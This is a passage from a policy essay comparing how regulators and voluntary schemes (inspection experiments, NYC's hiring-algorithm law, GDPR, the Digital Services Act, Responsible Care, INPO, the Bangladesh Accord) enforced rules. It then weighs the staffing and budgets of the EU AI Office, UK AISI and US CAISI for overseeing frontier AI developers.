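Random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. When it was free to choose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the results to model the regulator's choices and estimated that an inspection it chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is less secure than the experimental finding that doubling inspections did little. The regulator's choices were also far from perfect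 because its information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Random inspections worked in California but hardly worked in Gujarat, probably in part because random visits in Gujarat often found moderate violations, which the regulator rarely punished severely. California's inspectors were visiting small firms in dangerous industries, where a hazard may be cheap to fix once someone has pointed it out. Still, Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most.

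These results suggest that headcount is a poor measure of enforcement capacity. If the Gujarat estimate is right, ten inspections chosen by the regulator achieve as much as thirty random ones. The audit experiment supports the same conclusion, because audits became much more accurate although their number hardly changed.

Headcount still limits what a regulator can do, and a very small agency may be unable to collect the information it needs to choose its targets. But the share of real breaches that an overseer finds would be a better measure of capacity. A second team can estimate this share by repeating a sample of the overseer's checks, as the colleges did with the auditors in Gujarat. For AI, the second team could plant known faults in a model and count how many the testers find, which would be more informative than comparing staff numbers at AISI and the AI Office.

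An overseer of frontier AI also chooses its targets differently. It has to decide which models, dangerous capabilities and safety claims to examine, rather than which companies to visit, because there are so few developers. To make those decisions, it needs people who know how such systems fail.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 comes about as close as any AI law to being a binding rule without inspectors. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can impose civil penalties.

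Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some did not use such software at all. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer with no duty to publish an audit from one that is ignoring the duty, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

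In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a summary from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that tried to comply and made a mistake.

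The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the inspectors' work, as the colleges had done in Gujarat. In a review of 32 companies, they found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the companies might have had a good defence, but if all 17 cases were real violations, the department was catching about one in seventeen. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and its reviews of companies.

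A better-staffed department would have found more violations, but the text of the law was also weak. Its fines, of up to $1,500 per violation, were small for a large employer. It let employers judge for themselves whether it applied, and it did not require them to register the software they used. An inspector would have needed to see how a company made its hiring decisions to know whether it had broken the law. The city could have reduced this problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it used such software.

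### Did a lack of resources slow down the GDPR?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy regulator in the country where it has its main European office. For Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies, that country is Ireland. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had about 110 staff at the end of 2018.

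In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major European cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Critics blamed a lack of money, among other things, and the regulator had complained about its budget. It had asked the Irish government for an extra €5.9 million for 2020 and received €1.6 million. But Helen Dixon, the commissioner at the time, denied that her office was failing to enforce the law. She said that cases against large companies raised new legal questions, and that her office's decisions would not survive an appeal unless it followed fair procedures. The regulator also pointed to the many complaints it had settled without a formal decision.

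The regulator later fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, Instagram €405 million in 2022, Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Its budget and staff had grown considerably in the meantime, which fits the view that it had been short of resources.

Limited capacity explains other parts of the record less well. Several of the largest fines resulted from other countries' authorities objecting to Ireland's proposals. The Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for WhatsApp, and no fine in the case that ended with €1.2 billion. In both cases the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, required a tougher result. A shortage of investigators cannot explain a proposal to impose no fine after the investigation is finished. Luxembourg's authority, though smaller than Ireland's, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

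Authorities also enforced the GDPR at different speeds. On the day it took effect, the campaign group noyb filed complaints about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The French authority fined Google €50 million within eight months, while the Irish regulator took more than four and a half years to decide the Facebook and Instagram cases. France had an easier task because it could act alone, whereas Ireland had to circulate its draft decisions to other authorities and deal with their objections. Ireland's delay therefore came from the procedure for joint decisions and the regulator's own caution, as well as from the shortage of resources.

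The delay mattered because Meta could keep operating in the disputed way until the decision came. In January 2023 the regulator announced that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. Meta switched to a different legal basis that April, almost five years after the duty began. The law did eventually change Meta's conduct. However, Meta and other companies have appealed against most of the largest fines, and under Irish law they do not have to pay until a court confirms them.

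### The Digital Services Act before its first fine

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to users. It puts the European Commission in charge of supervising the largest platforms, which avoids the GDPR's dependence on one national authority. The act also lets the Commission charge those platforms a fee for their supervision, so the law provides some of its own enforcement capacity.

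The first group of very large platforms had to comply from late August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine for breaking the act on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers who wanted data. That was more than 27 months after the duties began and almost two years after the Commission opened the case.

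Platforms changed a good deal before then. When the duties took effect, Meta and TikTok let European users choose to see content not selected using their personal profiles. They did not offer this choice everywhere, which suggests that the law caused the change. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by the groups they had joined, after the Commission had asked it for information. In April of that year, TikTok suspended a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, two days after the Commission opened proceedings. It later promised not to restore the programme in the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

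A law can change conduct long before anyone pays a fine. The new feed options came before the Commission had opened a single case, so the duty and the prospect of fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover seem to have been enough. In the other two cases, an official first had to notice a problem and ask about it. The platforms' early concessions were also mostly visible from the outside. Anyone can check whether a feed option exists, but it is much harder to check whether a company has properly assessed the risks of its recommendation system.

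New York's employers ignored a law that also required them to publish something visible. The main difference is probably that the Commission knew which platforms were covered, because it had named each one, and could threaten a much larger fine.

### From factories to AI developers

Factories and small employers respond when someone is likely to discover a breach and act on it. This should also hold for frontier AI companies, because it does not depend on anything specific to pollution or injuries. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, so there is little reason to expect an inspection to reduce dangerous behaviour at an AI company by 9%.

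Rewarding evaluators for accuracy would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, partly because AI evaluations are harder to check. The Gujarat audit reform worked because dishonest readings were easy to identify. An engineer could return to the same outlet a few days later and test for the same pollutants with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no agreed instrument of this kind for most dangerous capabilities, so a second evaluator who gets a different result may have found a false report or may have used a different test.

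The Californian firms were also small, and an inspector may have known more about safety than anyone who worked there. A frontier developer usually knows its model better than a government does, so it will learn less from a routine visit. Specialist testers can still find faults the developer has missed, but they need to be far more skilled than ordinary workplace inspectors.

The small number of frontier developers could make fines and publicity more effective. Mills learned from fines on other mills in their state, and frontier developers presumably watch each other at least as closely. They also compete for a limited supply of researchers, who can easily move to a rival. If employers improve safety because they fear how their workers will respond to bad publicity, as Johnson found, AI developers should have the same fear. Its strength would depend largely on whether their staff regard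 the breach as serious.

Frontier developers' wealth makes enforcement harder. A $40,000 fine is trivial for them, and even the €1.2 billion fine on Meta was only about 1% of its annual revenue. Rich companies can also afford years of litigation, which a small employer in California could not. An AI regulator therefore needs lawyers as well as testers from early on, because a correct technical finding is of little use if the company can delay its effect until the model is obsolete.

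The GDPR and the Digital Services Act are probably better guides to how frontier developers will behave than the factory studies, because they involve very rich companies with complicated products. Some of those companies, such as Meta and Google, also develop frontier models. The evidence from these laws is weaker, though. Without a control group, nobody can say precisely how much of the change in companies' behavior came from the law and how much from the officials who enforced it.

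## When have voluntary schemes changed what firms do?

A voluntary scheme has only the powers its members agree to give it, and the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with very few. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), trace the programme to a collapse in public trust. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to restore its reputation by itself.

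### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures a company should have but set no targets for cutting pollution. One called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could meet it by using less office paper.

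Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, though a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any companies, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish each other.

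King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants using data from 1987 to 1996. Federal law already required these plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and calculated the emissions expected of a plant of a given size and line of business. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the expected amount, and they compared how quickly members' and non-members' scores improved.

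Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, but members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and on some estimates they improved more slowly. In one comparison, the annual improvement rate rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 for non-members and by about 2 for members. When the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies, members' improvement was no longer significantly slower. There is therefore only weak evidence that Responsible Care worsened its members' performance, and no sign that it improved it.

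Chemical companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to join. The usual worry about AI schemes is the reverse, that only careful companies will volunteer. Chemical companies with worse records to hide had more to gain from joining. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

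King and Lenox's explanation is that membership could act as a "smoke screen". A company could join, enjoy the better reputation and skip the work, because outsiders could not distinguish it from members that had changed. After an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been careless. In the deterrence model, the legal penalty (F) was zero, the chance of detection (p) was low, and membership may even have reduced the reputational loss after an accident (R).

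They also argue that the members mainly wanted to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch, by contrast, lose their own income if the fish run out.

The failure became known only because a law required every plant to publish its emissions. King and Lenox note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

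### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The early programme may have done better on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted the accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But if dangerous plants are more likely to belong to the programme, this comparison is weak evidence of its effect.

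To get around the problem, the researchers needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but did not affect accidents directly. They used the share of hazardous air pollutants in its toxic emissions. Federal rules already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company with a high share could join without much extra cost. The researchers estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a fall of 69%.

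This result is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone is not significant. It also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants had. That is possible if members ran much more dangerous plants, but so large a difference is hard to establish through statistical adjustment.

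If the result is right, the companies' own interests probably explain it. Accidents raised insurance and liability costs, and companies could often prevent them through closer attention from senior managers. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring chief executives to sign annual reports and answer to their counterparts at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually meant buying new equipment, which might bring no return because the law did not regulate several of the pollutants. A scheme without sanctions can apparently help firms do what is already profitable, but there is little evidence that it can make them accept a real loss.

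### What outside certification added

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the criticism of Responsible Care. An industry spokesman replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member also needed an independent auditing firm to certify its management system. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits and had to renew the certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

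Third-party certification seems to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared plants owned by members of a voluntary program with other chemical plants, before and after the program required certification. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

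The most likely reason is that the auditors checked only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and the goals could still be modest. The auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself and sent the results to a regulator that could close the plant.

The share of Responsible Care's activities covered by government rules also rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Members and non-members therefore had to do many of the same things, so certification could add less. An AI safety scheme could likewise lose its separate effect if its promises become law, although it might have helped lawmakers decide what to require.

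### How large are the effects of voluntary programmes?

Vidovic and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes. The results vary too much to support a typical figure for how far the programmes reduce pollution. Several studies found large reductions, others found none, and two found that members of Responsible Care did worse than non-members.

Researchers disagree about whether the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%, reduced pollution. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites one study that found significant reductions and a later one that found the effect disappeared after accounting for changes over time. If emissions are falling everywhere, a company that joins a programme can appear to have kept its promise while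 doing only what it would have done anyway.

The results are better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors. In the two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others, although another study found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, yet only ISO 14001 seems to work. Selection may partly explain the difference. Companies usually choose whether to adopt ISO 14001, and those that do may already be keen to improve, whereas Responsible Care made certification compulsory for all its members.

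### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from that fear. It draws on well over 100 interviews and concludes that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful.

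Teams from INPO, including experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and watch how people work. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's president has traditionally revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives whose businesses it endangers. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, adds that the evaluations affect what members pay for insurance.

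INPO keeps its reports confidential because it believes that plant staff would otherwise be less candid. A poor result can still hurt a member company, since insurers and other chief executives hear about it. A private finding, such as one of AISI's, can therefore still change what a company does if someone who receives it can penalize the company for ignoring it.

The industry's performance improved greatly. INPO says that the typical American plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to record lows. It also admits to setbacks, such as a rise in emergency reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO has an interest in describing its work as a success, but Ho Nieh, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, agrees. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho,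 2026) quotes him as saying that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### How much of INPO's success was voluntary?

No law gives INPO its authority, and its standards go beyond what the NRC requires. But a company cannot run a reactor without a licence from the NRC, which can inspect the plant and order it to shut down. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. A member that ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

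INPO had other advantages that schemes in most industries lack. It had few members, and has only 22 today. Government regulation of electricity also limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

INPO's contribution is hard to separate from other causes. Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies often had a financial reason to improve safety, since preventing shutdowns saved them money. One INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

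Most plausibly, INPO supplied much of the enforcement capacity, while the NRC supplied the legal threat. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon* reports that the commission wanted the oil and gas industry to create a body like INPO to supplement government regulation.

A new group of nuclear companies may soon provide the missing comparison. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's voluntary scheme for reactor suppliers. Others said they might join, and INPO had begun talks with several more, so this may be only a delay. But an adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

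The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which Nieh has partly justified by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. This makes sense if INPO can maintain high standards on its own. But if its members listen to it partly because the NRC is watching, fewer inspections could weaken the self-regulation that was supposed to replace them.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

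Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of the regulator more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, report them promptly and fix them. A company that uses this policy in effect promises to police itself. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which then complied better with the law.

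Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. A manager who wants to spend money on compliance has a stronger case if an inspector may visit, and worries less about the cost if rivals face the same scrutiny.

Plants were less likely to keep a promise to police themselves if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that such threats can weaken a company's own sense of duty, much as Frey's theory of crowding-out predicts. But regulators do not make threats at random, so the threatened plants may have been less committed from the start. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, so self-policing works worst for the companies that most need to change.

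This seems to conflict with the view of Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that he thinks effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The two views are compatible if the kind of threat matters. A general prospect of regulation gives the whole industry a reason to make its scheme work, whereas a threat against one company may produce only a hurried promise. Routine inspection avoids this problem because the regulator learns whether the company has kept its promise, whatever prompted it.

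### The Accord and the Alliance

INPO and Responsible Care differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of legal form. A comparison of two schemes in Bangladesh comes closer. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within three months, clothing companies had set up two schemes to inspect and repair their suppliers' factories.

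| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | More than 200 companies, many of them European, and trade unions | Fewer than 30 companies, mostly North American |
| **Legal form** | Contract between companies and unions, with binding arbitration | Agreement among companies, with no right for unions to enforce it |
| **Factories** | About 1,600 | About 600 to 700 |
| **Repairs complete by late 2018** | About 90% | 93% |

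The Accord and the Alliance both paid qualified engineers to inspect factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, used broadly the same technical standards, and published information about the repairs. The main legal difference was that unions could take a company to arbitration under the Accord if it failed to make its suppliers carry out repairs or failed to help them find the money. The Alliance's members made weaker commitments, mostly to each other.

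The stricter contract did not lead to a visibly higher repair rate. One reason is that it bound the clothing companies, while the factory owners had to make the repairs. An owner who refused faced much the same sanction under either scheme, losing every member company as a customer. Each scheme cut off more than 100 factories, so owners had good reason to believe the threat.

The two percentages are hard to compare, though. Each scheme calculated its own figure, and a missing sign counts much the same as a cracked column in a percentage of repairs. Several hundred factories supplied companies in both schemes, so the Alliance's figure includes some repairs that the Accord helped bring about. In *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), four labour rights groups compared the public records for shared factories and argued that the Alliance had described some as "on track" when important repairs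 were long overdue. The groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check the records they used.

The schemes also influenced each other. Campaigners criticised American companies for refusing to sign the Accord, which gave the Alliance a strong reason to show that it could do just as well. The Alliance might have achieved less without a binding scheme to compare it with.

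The contract did give unions a way to act against companies they believed were not complying. In 2016 two global union federations began arbitration against two clothing companies, which they accused of failing to get dangerous factories repaired on time. One settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs, and the other on undisclosed terms. The Alliance gave unions no similar remedy. Two cases among more than 200 companies would barely affect the average repair rate, even if they made a large difference to the workers in those factories.

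The Bangladeshi government oversaw roughly 1,500 other factories, most of which did not supply members of either scheme. Its building and labour laws applied to all the factories, but repairs in this group were much slower. These factories tended to be smaller and poorer, so weak inspection was not the only reason. Still, factories under the same national law did much better when they had well-funded inspectors and customers who were prepared to stop buying from them.

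With inspectors and commercial pressure roughly equal, legal form had little visible effect on repairs at the average factory. A binding contract was more useful against the occasional company that did not do its share.

### Conditions to check in an AI scheme

The successful schemes shared several features that the early Responsible Care programme lacked, though these cases are too few to prove which features a voluntary scheme needs. Each shared feature suggests a question to ask about a scheme for frontier AI.

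| Condition | What to check for AI |
|---|---|
| Outsiders examine the danger itself, not just procedures | Do testers run their own tests on the model, or only review the developer's documents? |
| Poor results reach someone who can impose a cost | Has a customer, insurer, investor or regulator ever acted on a bad result? |
| Leaving is expensive | What would a developer lose in the month after it withdrew? |
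| Nearly all the firms that could cause the harm take part | Which frontier developers are outside the scheme, and do new ones join? |
| Someone with legal or commercial power stands behind the scheme | Who could stop or delay a release if a developer ignored the testers? |

The burden a safeguard places on a developer also matters. A developer may adopt an inexpensive fix that makes its product more reliable as soon as a tester points out the fault, even if the scheme meets few of these conditions. A fix that delays a release by three months while a rival launches its own model is a much harder test. A scheme's record on easy fixes is therefore weak evidence of what it could achieve when a safeguard is more burdensome. The most informative cases are those in which a developer gave up revenue or a lead over its competitors because of what outsiders found.

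Some of the conditions can substitute for each other. Bangladesh had a weak state inspectorate, but the clothing companies could ruin a factory by taking their orders elsewhere. INPO did not publish its grades, but insurers and the NRC backed it. Competent outside examination is harder to replace, because customers and regulators cannot react to a danger that nobody has found.

Wide participation is hard to replace too, especially when one firm's accident can harm everyone. Participation may also decline over time. INPO's founders joined after an accident that threatened all of them, but most of the new reactor companies have never run a plant and have less to lose. Similarly, a new AI developer could have a capable model but no established business for a scandal to damage.

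## Who oversees frontier AI, and with what staff and money?

Among Western governments, the AI Office in Brussels, AISI in London and CAISI in Washington do most of the oversight of frontier developers. California and New York have also given state officials powers over the same companies. There are perhaps ten such developers, so a body can be very small compared with other regulators and still have several people for each firm.

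| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers over developers** | Since August 2026: demand documents and access to models, order changes or withdrawal, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None; tests by agreement | None; tests by agreement |
| **Total staff** | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Perhaps 30 to 40, judging by its budget |
| **Technical staff on frontier models** | Most of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit (2026) | More than 100 (2026) | Some of the above |
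| **Money** | €46.5 million at its launch | £66 million a year (2026) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over 2025 and 2026 |
| **Pay** | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Above normal civil service rates (2025) | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) |

### Why counts of the AI Office's staff differ

Published counts of staff at the European Commission's AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different parts of the office. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. Only the compliance and safety units supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The other four work on areas such as robotics and AI in health care.

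| Count | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | The whole office | September 2025, and still on the Commission's web page in May 2026 |
| More than 140 | The whole office | Between April and July 2026 |
| 71 | The compliance and safety units together | August 2026 |
| 36 to "over 40" | The safety unit | April to September 2026 |
| About 40 | Extra posts in the compliance and safety units, not yet filled | Expected during 2027 |

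Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, gave the figures of more than 140 and over 40 in a parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web counted 36 people in the safety unit at the end of July. By late September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Such small differences could be due to people joining and leaving, or to whether support staff are counted. If the safety unit has 38 people, the compliance unit has about 33.

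McNeil (2026) wrote in a widely read report, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the office was gaining 38 more people as its powers began. This seems to be wrong. The existing safety unit has 38 people, so McNeil probably mistook them for new recruits.

Even the figure of 71 overstates how many people examine frontier models. Virkkunen said that a majority of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which could mean anything from about 20 people to nearly all of them. Politis reports that the office now also oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI systems inside the largest online platforms. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for these extra duties and for a scheme that lets companies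 try out AI under supervision. The 40 posts expected in 2027 may be part of that plan, so adding the two numbers could count the same jobs twice.

The EU AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By December it had only about 85. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a figure of more than 125 in the autumn of 2025, with another 35 due by the end of the year. Those hires would have brought the total to 160, but it was only 145 in July 2026.

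The next increase is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes the 40 posts depend on the 2027 budget and reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment. Some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and case managers, whom the office also needs but who will not increase the number of people who can test models.

The office also has some outside help that the headcount excludes. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it on general-purpose models. Christoph explains that the panel can trigger an evaluation by warning of a systemic risk, and that the office can appoint panel members to carry it out. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered that agency access to Mythos.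 However, panel members serve part-time for two-year terms, so they are better suited to answering a hard question than to tracking a developer across successive models.

### The calls for 160 and 200 staff

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, called for more than 200 staff in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) said only about 30 people were then working on the Act. The Commission had promised 80 extra staff for it a year earlier, but Voss thought the office had spread its recruits across other tasks, such as international coordination. He wanted most of the new staff to work on the most advanced models, because the office needed experts in every systemic risk as well as in markets and law.

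Voss's figure of 200 matches the number of staff Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, and was not built up from a list of tasks. That team supervised roughly 25 very large platforms and search engines, so 200 people would have meant about eight for each. The AI Office's 71 people already amount to about seven for each of ten frontier developers. The comparison therefore supports 200 only if a frontier model takes much more work to examine than a platform does. This is plausible, because a platform's feed changes gradually, while a new model may be able to do things no earlier one could.

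Voss also compared the 30 people in Brussels with more than 150 at AISI and concluded that Britain had five times the capacity. This compares AISI's whole staff, including managers and policy officials, with only part of the AI Office. Comparing only technical staff would have been fairer, and would probably still have favoured Britain.

The think tank Pour Demain has proposed a lower number and a later date. According to Christoph, it found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This figure is separate from the 2025 staffing target for the whole office. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, some of whom will work on other parts of the Act.

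In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups took up the complaint, warning that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web. The break-in at Hugging Face came after their warning and probably made the shortage look more urgent without changing the number of staff anyone had asked for.

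National authorities, which oversee most other AI systems, may be worse off. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* reported concerns that they would lack both money and people who could understand what companies told them. If so, they will turn to the AI Office for advice, taking up more of its experts' time.

### Britain's lead in technical staff

AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. The technical team has since grown by at least a tenth, and it alone is larger than the AI Office's two enforcement units combined.

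Britain's AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that the EU's AI Office began with. Both sums were start-up funding, so they are a poor guide to annual spending. AISI's current budget of £66 million comes to about £264,000 (roughly $356,000) for each of its 250 employees, though much of that pays for computing power and outside research as well as salaries.

AISI could also recruit without some of the usual civil service rules. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had set out to create something like a startup inside the state. AISI hired senior people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such recruits know where a developer's weak points are likely to be. They may also have friends and sometimes shares at their former companies, which can make the body that hires them less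 independent.

### How much money does the American centre need?

CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News, although most of the leading developers are American. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the budget slightly higher, at about $15 million for 2026, because it counts a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for that year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million spread over two years.

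The Institute for Progress estimated how much the centre would need by listing the tasks the Trump administration had given it and pricing each one. Its main assumption is that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, $195,200 in salary plus overheads. This is very close to AISI's spending per employee, which makes the assumption more credible. At this rate, $10 million would pay for just under 30 people and $15 million for just over 40, if the centre spent all of it on technical staff.

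The estimate covers two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre, costing $26 million a year, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre, costing $84 million, could do everything the administration has asked of it. That would pay for roughly 200 people, making it a little smaller than AISI. Spending the same share of the national budget as Britain would take $850 million, although that figure reflects the size of the American budget more than the cost of testing models.

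| Sum per year | Who gave or proposed it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, for 2026 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, for a limited centre |
| $27 million | The White House, in its budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, for an equipped centre |
| Close to $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte, in January 2026 |

Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, gave this figure at a hearing that FedScoop covered in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's request would nearly triple the centre's regular funding, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos.

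Some assumptions behind the $84 million estimate could be too optimistic. The Institute for Progress allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and says this is in line with AISI. But in 2025 only 90 of AISI's 250 employees were technical. Unless most of the other 160 worked on policy, which the estimate treats separately, a centre like AISI would need far more support staff than the estimate allows. The estimate also assumes that tests can last for many years without major changes, but frontier models improve so quickly that a test may become easy for them before its designers finish it.

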